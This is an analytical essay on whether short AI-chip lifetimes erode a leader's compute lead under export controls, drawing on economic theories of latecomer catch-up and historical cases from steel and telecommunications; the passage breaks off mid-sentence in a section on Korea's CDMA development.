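If a latecomer that relies on foreign chips can no longer buy them, e^(−δt) of its foreign stock remains after t years. With a retirement rate δ of 0.1, that is 74% after three years and 61% after five. With a δ of 0.3, it is 41% and 22%. To keep its total compute constant, the latecomer would have to add compute from its own factories at a yearly rate of 10% to 30% of its stock. Short chip lifetimes therefore reduce the benefit of stockpiling before a ban.

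The decline could also come late and suddenly. If every chip lasted exactly three years and four months, and imports had been growing 2.5-fold a year before they stopped, about 74% of the foreign stock would remain after two years, 28% after three, and none four months later.

Owners can slow the decline by repairing chips. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) reports that about a dozen small Chinese companies were offering to fix advanced Nvidia chips. Two of them, in Shenzhen, mostly repaired H100s, which the United States banned from sale to China before the chip launched. If repairs lowered δ from 0.3 to 0.2, 55% of a cut-off stock would remain after three years instead of 41%.

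The leader's growth reduces a stockpile's relative size more than chip wear does. If the leader's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, it becomes nearly 16 times larger in three years, so even a stockpile that never lost a chip would fall to about 6% of its former size relative to the leader's. With a δ of 0.3, it would fall to about 3%.

For a latecomer that wants a particular military system and doesn't need parity, the absolute amount of work its old chips can do may matter more than the size of the gap. Better algorithms increase that amount. *GATE* distinguishes hardware improvements, which benefit only new chips, from software improvements, which benefit every chip in service. It cites estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months. A cut-off stock with a δ of 0.3 loses 26% of its chips in a year, but at that pace of software progress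 it could still do 1.2 to 1.9 times as much useful training as the year before. To get this gain, the latecomer's developers would have to learn of new algorithms as quickly as the leader's do.

A complete halt is also an extreme case. When tighter rules on the H20 interrupted official Nvidia exports, Huawei became China's leading source of AI computing power by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

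### What the equation leaves out

The equation counts compute in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI calculates from each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers. Actual performance also depends on memory and on the connections between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes both in a separate measure of the world's capacity to run AI agents, which grew 4.6-fold in a year while ordinary compute grew 2.6-fold. At 4.6-fold growth, an inherited lead's share of total capacity would halve in about five months even if no chips retired. A latecomer can also make more chips without closing the compute gap, since Epoch AI expects Huawei's memory shortage to ease by 2028 while Nvidia's lead in performance per chip widens.

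The equation leaves out limits on electricity supply, although scarce power makes owners retire old chips earlier. A country with less efficient chips runs short of power sooner. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts for its computing equipment, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. OpenAI's data centres had about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimate of their compute.

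Weak software can leave part of a chip's rated speed unused. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, badly documented and full of bugs, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. Better software would raise the output of every installed Chinese chip, which could close part of the gap without any new chips.

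National totals also don't show how many chips a developer can use together. The largest training runs need very large clusters, and the Horinger site has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is about as large as the world's largest AI data centre was in August 2024. Since then, the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute*. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

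A latecomer could partly compensate by giving a large share of its chips to one developer. OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half in total. If a latecomer has a tenth of the leader's compute and gives half of it to one developer, while the leader's largest developer has 15% of the leader's compute, the tenfold gap between the countries shrinks to a threefold gap between the developers.

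## Why latecomers sometimes overtake leaders

A latecomer that starts far behind in compute can catch up only if its output grows faster than the leader's for years. Latecomers have done this in other industries, and economists have several theories of how. Few of these depend on equipment wearing out quickly, and the oldest depends on equipment wearing out slowly.

### Old equipment and borrowed technology

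In *Imperial Germany and the Industrial Revolution* (1915), the American economist Thorstein Veblen argued that industrialising first had put Britain at a disadvantage. Germany adopted British methods later, without the equipment Britain had built for earlier versions of them. British railways, for example, still used small goods wagons. Larger ones would have been cheaper to run, but the tracks, sidings and loading equipment suited the small ones, so changing the wagons meant changing nearly everything else.

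Veblen's mechanism requires equipment that lasts a long time and fits together in a way that prevents owners from replacing it piece by piece. AI chips are replaced within years, so the leader can choose new ones nearly as often as the latecomer does. On this theory, short chip lifetimes protect the leader. Data-centre buildings are closer to Veblen's railways because old buildings may not suit new servers, but an owner can put up one new building without rebuilding all the others.

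In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron (1962) argued that Marx was only half right to say that poorer countries follow the path of richer ones. A backward country could industrialise at a different speed and in a different way because it was backward. The further behind it was, the more technology it could borrow, and the more likely its industry was to begin with a sudden spurt and very large plants. The economist Keun Lee (2005), in *Making a Technological Catch-up*, gives steel as an example. Latecomers could build steel plants at an efficient scale because the technology had matured enough for suitable equipment to exist by the time they entered.

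Gerschenkron's latecomers also needed someone to pay for their plants, which banks did in Germany and the state did in Russia. The Chinese state can pay for chip factories, but it has much less control over whether foreign suppliers may sell China the best equipment. Export controls target this part of Gerschenkron's mechanism.

### How experience can hold a leader back

A latecomer might also win with a technology that the leader has good reason to reject. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) presents a mathematical model of how this could happen. In the model, gradual improvement comes from practice, so it favours the country that already produces the most, but major breakthroughs make much of that practice irrelevant and "require that nations start fresh".

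The model has two countries with equal workforces, which produce food and manufactured goods. Both are equally good at growing food. In manufacturing, output per worker is A(E), where E is the country's experience, measured as the total it has produced with that technology. A(E) rises with experience, but more and more slowly. Overtaking then happens in five steps.

1. The leader has more experience, so it makes the manufactured goods while the latecomer grows food. If people spend a share m of their income on manufactured goods, wages in the leading country are m/(1 − m) times those in the other. With m at 75%, they are three times as high.
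2. A new technology appears. It is better than the old one for equal amounts of experience, but the leader has a lot of experience with the old technology and none with the new. For the leader, A_new(0) is therefore less than A_old(E), and its companies don't switch.
3. The latecomer's companies adopt the new technology if their low wages outweigh its low initial productivity. This requires A_new(0)/A_old(E) to exceed (1 − m)/m.
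4. The latecomer learns quickly because it is new to the technology, while the leader has little left to learn about the old one.
5. If the new technology has enough potential, the latecomer becomes the more productive manufacturer, and the countries swap places.

Some invented numbers show why the two countries choose differently at the start.

| Producer | Hourly wage | Units per hour | Labour cost per unit |
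|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, old technology | $30 | 10 | $3.00 |
| Leader, new technology | $30 | 4 | $7.50 |
| Latecomer, old technology | $10 | 2 | $5.00 |
| Latecomer, new technology | $10 | 4 | $2.50 |

Switching would more than double the leader's costs, but it halves the latecomer's and lets its companies undercut the leader.

The leader's companies could foresee all this and still not switch. In the model, companies learn from the experience of their whole national industry, so a company that switched early would bear the extra cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Each company therefore does better by waiting. Brezis and colleagues point out that a well-informed government could solve the problem by subsidising the new technology.

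Brezis and colleagues' main historical example is the Netherlands, which led Europe in shipping, banking and trade. The Dutch took little interest in cotton spinning, but the English, who were poorer, took it up. In 1700, Dutch output per person was about 50% higher than Britain's, but by 1820 Britain was ahead. Brezis and colleagues also suggested that Japan might be overtaking the United States, but Japan's growth stalled during the 1990s. Even economists with a good theory of overtaking can misjudge when it is happening.

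They list four conditions for it:

1. Wage costs are much higher in the leading country than in the challenger.
2. Experienced producers find the new technology unproductive at first.
3. Experience with the old technology is not much use with the new one.
4. The new technology can eventually become much more productive than the old.

A new generation of AI chips clearly meets only the last of these conditions. Chinese wages are lower than American ones, but an advanced chip factory spends much more on machines than on wages, so cheap labour saves it little. Nvidia's new chips outperform its old ones from the start, so American customers have good reason to buy them. Experience also carries over, because designers build on their previous chips and software, and manufacturers build on their previous process.

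Leading chipmakers adopt new process nodes even though these often start with a low yield, which seems to meet the second condition. Unlike the companies in the model, TSMC keeps much of what it learns inside the company, so it can expect to profit from a process that starts with a low yield. In Brezis and colleagues' terms, the yearly replacement of AI chips is gradual improvement, which strengthens the leader.

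The model would apply better to a radically different kind of chip, such as one that calculates with light. The controls could then have the same effect as the wage gap. Suppose Nvidia's best chip does 10 units of work per dollar, the best chip a Chinese company can get does 3, and the new kind does 4. Chinese buyers would adopt the new kind while American buyers stayed with Nvidia, so Chinese manufacturers would be the first to gain experience making it. This is a real risk of the controls, but it depends on a breakthrough, and it would exist even if chips lasted 30 years.

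### Windows of opportunity

Entering an established industry takes expensive plant, practical experience and a network of suppliers. A fundamental change in technology makes the leaders' existing plant and experience less valuable. Perez and Soete (1988), in *Catching up in technology*, analysed such changes as windows of opportunity. According to Lee, their idea was that some latecomers could skip heavy investment in the old technology and go straight to the new one. Carlota Perez also observed in 1988 that every country is a beginner when a new set of technologies emerges.

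Not all beginners are equally well placed, however. Lee reports that earlier research had identified production capacity, skilled people and advantages of location as factors that help latecomers leapfrog. A country without these could be unable to use a window of opportunity when it opens.

Keun Lee and Chaisung Lim (2001) studied Korean industries and distinguished three ways of catching up:

- In path-following, the latecomer goes through the same stages as the leader, but faster.
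- In stage-skipping, it leaves out some stages, as Samsung did when it entered the memory-chip business without making the earliest generations.
- In path-creating, it follows the leader for a time and then develops the technology in a direction of its own.

A Chinese chipmaker that works through the same process nodes as TSMC narrows the gap only if it moves through them faster. Skipping a node would save time, but the company would still need the machines and skills for the node after it.

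Lee and Franco Malerba (2017), in *Catch-up Cycles and Changes in Industrial Leadership*, widened the idea of a window to include changes in demand and government policy as well as technology. A new group of customers may want something the leaders don't sell, or a government may favour domestic producers. The outcome depends on how companies respond. *An evolutionary perspective on economic catch-up by latecomers* describes catching up as an uncertain process that nobody can plan in detail, because companies have different experience and understand the same event differently.

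Policy has already opened a window of this kind for Chinese chipmakers. Washington and Beijing both limit purchases of Nvidia's chips, so Chinese AI developers have a strong reason to buy domestic chips they might otherwise have rejected. This makes it much easier for Huawei and others to find customers, though it doesn't give them better chipmaking machines.

### What technology cycle time measures

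The erosion argument seems to get its most direct support from Lee's work on technology cycle time, the speed at which an industry's knowledge goes out of date. In *Capability Failure and Industrial Policy to Move beyond the Middle-Income Trap*, Lee (2013) advised latecomers to specialise in fields where knowledge goes out of date quickly.

Economists measure cycle time from patents. A patent lists earlier patents that it builds on or resembles, and researchers calculate the gap between its application year and theirs:

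cycle time = average of (application year of the new patent − application year of each patent it cites)

If a company applies for a patent in 2020 that cites patents from 2018, 2016 and 2011, the cited patents are two, four and nine years old, or five on average. Averaging this age over many patents gives the cycle time of a company, industry or country. A long cycle time means inventors still rely on old knowledge, which a newcomer would have to learn.

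Lee was trying to help countries escape the "middle-income trap", in which wages have risen too far for a country to compete in cheap goods but its companies can't yet compete in advanced ones. In the mid-1980s, Korea and Taiwan had to choose which advanced industries to enter. Pharmaceuticals and semiconductors would both have been more valuable exports than the clothing and calculators they had sold in the 1970s. Lee argues that semiconductors were the better choice because their cycle time was shorter, and that neither country would have done as well in pharmaceuticals. He acknowledges that he is judging with hindsight.

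He gives two main reasons for choosing short-cycle fields. A latecomer has less old technology to master, and it gets more chances to enter because new technologies appear more often. It should also have fewer patent conflicts with the leaders and pay them less in royalties. If it moves fast enough, it may even be the first to sell a new product.

### What the company, industry and country studies found

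Lee tested the idea with statistical studies at three levels. Korean companies tended to specialise in shorter-cycle technologies than American companies, and this specialisation was associated with higher profits. Across industries, latecomers caught up in fields with shorter cycles, while advanced countries had a larger share of patents in longer-cycle fields.

Until the mid-1980s, the patents of Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore had cycle times similar to or longer than those of rich countries and other middle-income countries. After that, their cycle times shortened considerably. Specialising in short-cycle technologies was associated with faster economic growth in these four economies, while in rich countries and the other middle-income countries, faster growth was associated with specialising in long-cycle technologies.

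The result for the other middle-income countries makes a general rule harder to support, since these are the countries Lee was advising. The successful group also contains only four economies, which had much else in common. Korea, for example, was also pushing its companies to export and subsidising their research during this period. The studies show that short cycles accompanied catching up in East Asia, but they are weaker evidence that short cycles caused it.

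Lee (2013) addressed some of these doubts in *Hypothesizing a theory of technological turning points*, a chapter of his book. He considered whether one variable could explain something as complex as technological development, and defended cycle time by arguing that it reflects many other changes and explains more than alternatives such as technological opportunity. He also accepted that short-cycle technologies may not be the only route for latecomers.

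A short cycle time can reflect rapid growth in patenting as well as rapid obsolescence. Suppose knowledge never went out of date and inventors chose their citations at random from all earlier patents. If the number of new patents a year had always grown at a continuous rate of 5%, the average cited patent would be 20 years old. At 20% growth, it would be five years old, because most patents would be recent. Researchers therefore need to allow for growth before they conclude that old knowledge has lost its value.

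Latecomers to the semiconductor industry started mainly in its more mature technologies. In *Technology life cycle and specialization patterns of latecomer countries*, Triulzi (2014) divided the industry's patents into technological areas and judged how mature each area was from the patents' ages and lines of development. Until the end of the 1990s, companies from Taiwan, Korea and Singapore specialised mainly in the more mature areas, while American and Japanese companies were comparatively stronger in younger ones. This pattern changed in the early 2000s.

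Triulzi's finding doesn't contradict Lee's, because an industry can have a short cycle overall and still contain mature areas. But it makes leapfrogging look slower, because companies from these economies spent years in the established parts of a fast-moving industry before they became strong in the emerging parts.

### When short cycles cut learning short

Lee's later work describes short cycles as both helping and hurting newcomers. Existing technology goes out of date quickly, which makes it easier for newcomers to enter, but their own knowledge goes out of date just as quickly. They may have to start on the next technology before they have learned to use the current one well.

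Suppose a company needs three years to learn to make a new product competitively. If the product sells for 15 years, the company has 12 years to profit from what it learned. If a better product replaces it after four years, the company has one year, and if the replacement comes after two, the company never becomes competitive. It can avoid this only by learning faster or by using what it learned on one product to make the next.

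Latecomers benefit from short cycles only if they have enough "absorptive capacity", economists' term for the ability to understand and use outside knowledge. This could explain why the four Asian economies grew faster with short-cycle technologies while other middle-income countries did not. Lee argues that the problem in many developing countries is that private companies do no research at all, so a research subsidy has little to support. Governments there have to help companies learn how to do research.

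Korean companies built this ability slowly. In the 1960s and 1970s they bought packages of know-how that included printed instructions, training and visits from foreign engineers. LG Electronics signed its first contract of this kind in 1969, first reported research spending in its accounts for 1976 and applied for patents in 1978. Taiwan moved into laptop computers through a research consortium of companies and public institutes, and only after several earlier attempts failed.

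China is in a much stronger position than Korea was in 1969. Huawei and Alibaba already design AI chips, so China clearly has the capacity to absorb new knowledge in chip design. Manufacturing is a harder test, because a factory has to learn each process by running it, and a Chinese factory may not be able to get the machines it needs to practise on.

### Obsolete knowledge and retired equipment

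Technology cycle time is easy to confuse with chip lifetime. The theories of Perez and Soete, Brezis and colleagues, and Lee are about knowledge going out of date, while the erosion argument is about owners retiring chips.

Hardware and the knowledge of how to make it can lose value separately. When an American cloud company scraps its H100s, Nvidia and TSMC keep the knowledge they gained from designing and making them, and use it in the next generation of chips. In contrast, the arrival of digital television, which Lee cites as a case of leapfrogging, made much of the leaders' knowledge of analogue television less valuable while millions of analogue sets still worked.

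| | Owners replace equipment quickly | Equipment stays in use for a long time |
|---|---|---|
| Old knowledge loses its value | The leader's head start fades in both its stock and its skills | Latecomers can enter, but the leader still has its old stock |
| Old knowledge stays valuable | The leader has to keep buying, but remains better at making the equipment | The leader keeps both its stock and its skills |

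The erosion argument holds only if AI chips belong in the top left of this table. Data on chip lifetimes can show only that they belong on the left. Placing them in the top row would also require evidence that what chipmakers learned from past generations is of little use for the next.

Lee's classification of semiconductors as a short-cycle industry is some evidence for this, but patents record only part of what chipmakers know. Brezis and colleagues stress that much industrial knowledge is hard to write down and passes through personal contact. Patent citations don't capture, for example, an engineer's memory of which settings ruined last month's production. If unwritten knowledge lasts longer than patented knowledge, citation data will make the industry look more open to newcomers than it is.

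A company can replace all its AI chips without knowing how to make one, provided that someone will sell them to it. When export controls prevent the sale, the replacement cycle doesn't help a latecomer, which has to start manufacturing chips itself.

### Access to foreign knowledge

Catching up in manufacturing has usually meant learning from the leaders. Lee identified four stages from the experience of Korean and Taiwanese companies. A company first learns from foreigners how to run an assembly line, then acquires production technology using product and factory designs that the leaders provide. Later it learns to design its own versions of existing products, with help from specialist research firms and experts abroad. Finally, it creates new products by combining domestic and foreign knowledge.

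Lee found that access to foreign knowledge was critical at every stage, including the last. Companies got it by importing equipment, buying licences, attracting foreign investment and developing products jointly with foreign firms. They also opened research offices abroad, hired key researchers and bought foreign companies. The American controls restrict several of these channels directly, including imported equipment and help from American engineers.

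Lee describes a "crisis" that latecomers face when they start designing their own products, because many of the leading companies stop selling them licences. He also sees this crisis as a window of opportunity, since a latecomer that succeeds in designing its own product may skip a stage of development or create a new path. People who think export controls will backfire can reasonably cite this argument.

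According to Lee, a company that tries to leapfrog in this way risks choosing the wrong technology or standard and failing to find its first customers. Governments can reduce both risks by backing a standard and helping to create a market. Export controls reduce the second risk for Chinese chipmakers by keeping out much of the foreign competition, but they don't help them choose the right technology.

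Export controls also restrict latecomers more than the refusals in Lee's account did. Individual companies refused because they did not want to help a competitor, and a latecomer could look for another seller. A Korean company that couldn't buy a licence for a chip design could still buy foreign machines to make chips of its own design. Export controls bind every American supplier of the restricted items, and some allied suppliers too.

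## Steel: durable plants that held the leaders back

American companies dominated world steelmaking in the first half of the twentieth century. Japan took the lead in about 1980, and in 1998 the Korean company POSCO overtook Japan's Nippon Steel in output (Lee and Ki, 2017, *Rise of latecomers and catch-up cycles in the world steel industry*). The American decline resembles what Veblen saw in Britain's railways, because American companies owned many furnaces that were out of date but still worked.

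### The oxygen furnace and continuous casting

A large steelworks makes iron in a blast furnace, then turns it into steel in a second furnace that removes most of the carbon. In the early 1950s the second furnace was usually an open hearth, in which burning fuel heated a shallow bath of iron and scrap. The basic oxygen furnace, which an Austrian company introduced in 1952, blows oxygen into the molten iron through a pipe. The oxygen burns off the carbon, and the reaction supplies most of the heat. The new furnace took about 45 minutes per batch instead of six hours (Nakamura and Ohashi 2005, *Technology Adoption, Learning by Doing, and Productivity*).

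Continuous casting sped up the next step. Steelmakers used to pour molten steel into moulds, remove the solid blocks, reheat them and roll them into rough shapes, which could take seven hours or more. A continuous caster pours the steel through an open-ended mould and produces the rough shape directly, in one to two hours. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Benefits of Increased Use of Continuous Casting by the U.S. Steel Industry* (1979) estimated that the process yielded at least 10% more product from the same molten steel and cut total energy use by about 10%.

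Japan adopted both inventions quickly. Basic oxygen furnaces made 4.1% of its steel in 1957 and 83.4% in 1968. The Office also compared countries by the percentage of their steel that they cast continuously:

| Country | 1969 | 1975 | 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 4.0 | 31.1 | 50.9 |
| Italy | 3.1 | 26.9 | 41.3 |
| West Germany | 7.3 | 24.3 | 38.0 |
| France | 0.6 | 12.8 | 27.1 |
| Canada | 11.8 | 13.4 | 20.2 |
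| United Kingdom | 1.8 | 8.4 | 15.5 |
| United States | 2.9 | 9.1 | 14.2 |

The Japanese figure for 1978 probably covers the year to March 1979, and another source gives 46.2%. Either way, the gap between Japan and the United States was small at the start of the decade and had grown large by the end.

### When to scrap a working furnace

An owner should keep an old plant as long as running it costs less than building and running a new one. As with old chips, the original purchase price doesn't matter.

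Suppose an old plant costs $80 per ton of steel to run, while a new plant costs $60 per ton to run plus $30 per ton to repay its construction cost. Building another plant of the old type would also cost $30 per ton.

| Choice | Running cost | Building cost | Total still to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader keeps its old plant | $80 | Already paid | $80 |
| Leader replaces it with a new plant | $60 | $30 | $90 |
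| Newcomer builds the old type | $80 | $30 | $110 |
| Newcomer builds the new type | $60 | $30 | $90 |

The leader saves $10 a ton by keeping the old plant, while the newcomer saves $20 a ton by choosing the new type. Both decisions are sensible, and the newcomer ends up with the better equipment.

The old plant puts the leader at a disadvantage if the price of steel later falls. At $75 a ton, the plant loses $5 on every ton and should close unless the price is likely to recover. The newcomer's plant still earns $15 a ton above its running cost, so it should stay open even though that doesn't fully repay the cost of building it.

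The oxygen furnace's actual advantage was smaller than in this example. Tarr (1980), in *On the Explanation of the Efficient Diffusion of Technology Across Nations*, cites an estimate that it saved at most $1.10 a ton in running costs compared with an open hearth, and could cost over $7 a ton more to run when scrap was cheap. Building one cost about $18 per ton of yearly capacity. Even with the full saving, an owner who replaced a good open hearth would have needed more than 16 years to recover that cost, before counting interest.

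For new capacity, however, two United Nations studies, in 1959 and 1962, concluded that nobody should build any more open hearths, and Tarr thought companies should have stopped after 1956. American companies were still adding open hearths as the oxygen furnace came into use in Europe and Japan, according to Advanced Materials & Processes (2016), an engineering magazine. These nearly new furnaces were the hardest to justify scrapping.

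A fast-growing industry can modernise without scrapping much. Japanese steel output grew 15.2% a year from 1957 to 1968. If a country growing at that rate kept all its old furnaces and built oxygen furnaces only for the extra output, the oxygen furnaces would make about 79% of its steel after 11 years. At 2% growth, they would make about 20%. Japan also closed old furnaces. The open hearth's share of output fell from 87.2% to 7.5%, so open-hearth tonnage more than halved while total output more than quadrupled.

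Growth helps only if the new plants use the better technology. The Soviet plan for 1959 to 1965 assigned 79% of new steelmaking capacity to open hearths, although the country had been making steel commercially in a version of the oxygen furnace since 1956.

### Were American companies slow or sensible?

Adams and Dirlam (1966), in *Big Steel, Invention, and Innovation*, accused the large American steelmakers of "innovative lethargy", noting that the biggest American companies had been the slowest to adopt the oxygen furnace. McAdams (1967), in *Big Steel, Invention, and Innovation, Reconsidered*, reopened the question by comparing the American industry with those of Europe and Japan. Two writers from U.S. Steel argued the same year that the new furnace was attractive for new facilities but not enough to justify scrapping modern open hearths. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but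 the replacement rule supports their argument.

Tarr, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, also defended the companies. He divided each country's increase in oxygen-furnace output by its increase in total steel output. A ratio above 100% means that the country was also replacing old furnaces. The US ratio was 132% for 1956 to 1964 and 356% for 1964 to 1974, while Japan's was 61% and about 100%. Tarr concluded that American managers had made efficient decisions and that other countries had larger shares of modern equipment mainly because their industries had grown faster.

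The American scores are less impressive than they look, because slow growth in total output makes the denominator small. If two countries each add 20 million tons of oxygen-furnace output, and total output rises by 20 million tons in one and 5 million in the other, they score 100% and 400%. The second country has replaced 15 million tons of old capacity, but the score doesn't measure whether it should have replaced 50 million. Tarr acknowledged that replacement inflated the measure.

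Oster (1982), in *The Diffusion of Innovation among Steel Firms*, compared individual plants at several large companies. Differences in adoption depended partly on plant features that determined whether the new furnace would be profitable, as the replacement rule predicts. They also depended on company size, so plant economics explains only part of the differences.

Licence prices also differed, according to Leonard Lynn's 1982 comparison of Japan and the United States, as quoted by Nakamura and Ohashi. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry organised the country's steelmakers to negotiate as a single buyer, and they paid less than half a cent per ton of steel over the 14-year licence. The patent's owners asked North American companies for 15 to 25 cents or more per ton. A 25-cent fee was small relative to the price of steel but a significant share of a saving of at most $1.10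 per ton.

The American companies' slow adoption of continuous casting is harder to defend. The Office of Technology Assessment blamed it mainly on how few new plants the United States had built, but also calculated that replacing the old equipment would probably return over 20% a year. In one of its middle cases, a caster cost $60 per ton of yearly capacity, saved $10 a ton in production costs and yielded extra product worth another $5 a ton, for a return of 25% a year.

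Steel companies replied that they had little capital to spare and could earn more from other projects, including replacing their remaining open hearths. They also objected to replacing equipment that wasn't fully depreciated, but depreciation should affect that choice only through taxes.

In the Office's figures, small American "mini-mills", which melt scrap in electric furnaces, cast about 80% of their steel continuously in 1978, compared with about 7% at the older integrated companies. Many of the mini-mills were new, so they had no old casting equipment to replace. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups made different products, and some kinds of steel were harder to cast continuously.

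Cheap credit can also make replacement worthwhile for the leader. If it cut the building cost in the example from $30 to $15 a ton, the total cost of a new plant would be $75 a ton, and even the leader should replace its old one. The Office gave favourable interest rates as the main reason Japan kept replacing casting equipment in the late 1970s, when its steelmakers had spare capacity and very low profits.

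American companies were probably right to keep good open hearths but too slow to adopt continuous casting. Being right about the furnaces did not keep them competitive. In 1981, GAO's *New Strategy Required For Aiding Distressed Steel Industry* reported to Congress that much of the industry could not compete with foreign producers.

### Learning to use a bought furnace

Japan did not invent the oxygen furnace, so its steelmakers had to learn how to run it. Nakamura and Ohashi estimate that switching initially lowered a Japanese plant's productivity by more than 14%, because much of its experience with open hearths did not apply to the new furnace. A loss like this deters the leader from switching in Brezis and colleagues' model. In Japan, however, the more productive plants were the most likely to switch, usually just after their productivity with the old furnaces had peaked.

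The largest Japanese producer, Yawata, then improved the furnace. Early versions tended to overflow with foam and gave off a lot of dirty gas. In 1962, after five years of trial and error, Yawata introduced a pipe with several nozzles that reduced the overflow and a system that captured the gas and reused its energy. Nakamura and Ohashi (2011), in *Effects of Re-invention on Industry Growth and Productivity*, attribute about 30% of the Japanese furnaces' productivity growth to these two changes. U.S. Steel and Bethlehem Steel later licensed them, and Japan eventually earned more in royalties from the gas system than it had paid for the original furnace.

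### How POSCO passed Nippon Steel

Korea began with much less experience. In 1968, the World Bank judged its plan for an integrated steelworks premature, and the government failed to get loans from the United States and Germany. President Park Chung-hee instead used about $100 million that Japan was paying as compensation for its colonial rule, according to Lee and Lee (2009) in *Case Study of POSCO*. The state also gave POSCO cheap long-term loans, tax breaks and discounts on rail, port and water charges. Foreign lenders later became more willing, and overseas loans paid for most of Korea's push into heavy industry between 1973 and 1979, according to *Asia's Next Giant*.

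Japanese companies designed POSCO's first plant, planned its purchases and trained its workers. POSCO lacked the expertise to judge the proposals, so it paid an Australian steelmaker to check them. The Korea Times (2010) describes steelmaking as a mature technology contained largely in the equipment, which Korea could buy from machinery suppliers. Workers still had to learn to use it, and more than 1,500 had trained abroad by 1979. POSCO cut the labour needed per ton of steel from 32.7 hours in 1975 to 9.6 in 1984, while Japan's figure fell from 10.8 to 6.5.

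Lee and Malerba explain that POSCO began with mature technology from Japan because it lacked the skills to take advantage of continuous casting, which was available in the 1970s. The second oil shock, a jump in oil prices that began in 1979, depressed the steel industry and made established companies less reluctant to sell their best technology. POSCO bought it at low prices for its second steelworks, at Gwangyang.

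Lee and Lee put POSCO's construction cost at about $400 per ton of capacity, compared with $590 in Japan and $820 in the United States. Even so, POSCO took 25 years from its first steel production to overtake Nippon Steel. Low wages, state support and good timing all helped POSCO, so the age of Japan's plants can explain only part of the change in leadership.

### What carries over to chips

The American steelmakers' handicap depended on their furnaces lasting a long time. Suppose the furnaces in the $80 example lasted only four years. The leader would have to rebuild a quarter of its capacity every year, and the new type would always be cheaper to build than the old, at $90 a ton instead of $110. After four years all its furnaces would be modern, and it would not have scrapped any that still worked. If furnaces lasted 40 years, it would have replaced only a tenth of them by then.

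AI chips are much closer to the four-year furnace, especially when power is scarce and owners retire them early. A country that leads in AI chips therefore doesn't get stuck with old equipment for decades, as American steelmakers did, so on this point the steel comparison counts against the erosion argument.

Long-lived plants also helped the leader, because an old furnace kept producing steel as long as the price covered its running cost. A leader in AI chips gets less of this benefit. The steel case therefore shows that short lifetimes spare the leader one well-known disadvantage, but not that they favour it overall. That disadvantage could return in chip factories, which outlast the chips they make, if the leading chipmakers stopped expanding and a rival kept building.

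A latecomer in chips also needs access to the best equipment, which steel's latecomers had. Japan licensed the Austrian furnace for a fraction of a cent per ton, and POSCO bought modern plant from companies it would later compete with. A slump in AI spending might make the makers of chipmaking machines as eager for customers as steel-plant suppliers were after the oil shock, but they would still need a licence to sell restricted machines to China.

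## Telecommunications and solar panels: catching up with bought equipment

A country can leapfrog an older technology as a user, by buying the newer one, or as a producer, by learning to make it. Buying takes money and a willing seller. Telephones provide well-known examples of both kinds of leapfrogging, which have different implications for AI chips.

### Countries that skipped the landline

In 2001, Nigeria had about 600,000 landlines for more than 120 million people. By 2010 it had about 87 million mobile subscriptions and still only about a million landlines, according to the International Telecommunication Union. Kenya had roughly 25 million mobile subscriptions that year and fewer than half a million landlines. Both countries bought their networks from foreign manufacturers, so they didn't have to learn to make telephone exchanges first.

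China is a more mixed case because it built landline and mobile networks at the same time. It had three landlines per 100 people in 1995, and its mobile subscribers rose from 4 million that year to 449 million in 2006, according to *Path-following or Leapfrogging in Catching-up* (Liu and Dalum, 2008). Over the same period, its landlines rose from 40 million to 371 million. Foreign companies supplied all the equipment for its first digital mobile networks, according to *The long march to catch-up* (Li, Capone and Malerba, 2019).

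The export controls block this kind of leapfrogging for AI chips. China has to catch up as a producer, so the spread of mobile phones through Africa is a poor guide to its prospects.

### Korea's telephone switch

In 1980, 619,000 South Koreans were on the official waiting list for a telephone. The black-market premium for a line was 1.8 million won, about ten months' average wages, according to Choo and Kang's *South Korea*. The country imported its switches, the machines that connect one telephone line to another, and was short of foreign currency to buy more.

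The government had decided in 1976 to develop a digital switch, which turns speech into numbers and routes calls by computer. *Leap Forward for Future Information Communications*, by the state research institute ETRI, describes the work. ETRI and its predecessor built prototypes with 96, 200 and then 500 lines. ETRI then asked for 24 billion won over five years, when a large factory cost about 5 billion won. The finished switch, TDX-1, entered commercial service in March 1986.

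Korea began with foreign knowledge, although ETRI presents the TDX as home-grown. The government licensed foreign switching technology and then pushed companies to replace imported content. The local share rose from 3% in 1984 to 70% in 1988, according to earlier research reviewed in Mani's *Keeping Pace with Globalisation* (2005). The TDX-1 also ran on hundreds of Z-80s, small, cheap American-designed processors that anyone could buy. The engineers' achievement was to make them work together as one reliable machine.

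The early TDX models were too small for big cities, so the telephone company put them mainly in rural areas. They carried 1.4 million lines by early 1990, about a tenth of the network, and about 35% of it by the mid-1990s. Foreign suppliers responded by cutting the prices of their large switches. The average price per line fell from $491 in 1989 to $237 in 1993. Mani cites the economist Lynn Mytelka's view that domestic competition caused the drop, but cheaper electronics probably contributed.

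Building one good switch did not guarantee a lasting industry. Brazil and India also developed digital switches in state-led projects, as Lee recounts, but then privatised and opened their markets, and foreign companies took over. Korea and China kept protecting their manufacturers, which went on to make mobile equipment.

### Korea's bet on CDMA

Korea's mobile industry started from an American invention, CDMA (code division multiple access), in which many phones share the same radio frequencies and the network gives each a different code to tell them apart. The Californian company Qualcomm had demonstrated CDMA, but nobody had used it in a commercial network. ETRI's *The Key Player that Opened the 1 Phone Per Person Era* dates the joint development agreement with Qualcomm to May 1991. ETRI paid Qualcomm $17 million and sent 20 employees there for a year to learn the technology, according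 to Korea IT Times' *CDMA comes into commercial use*.

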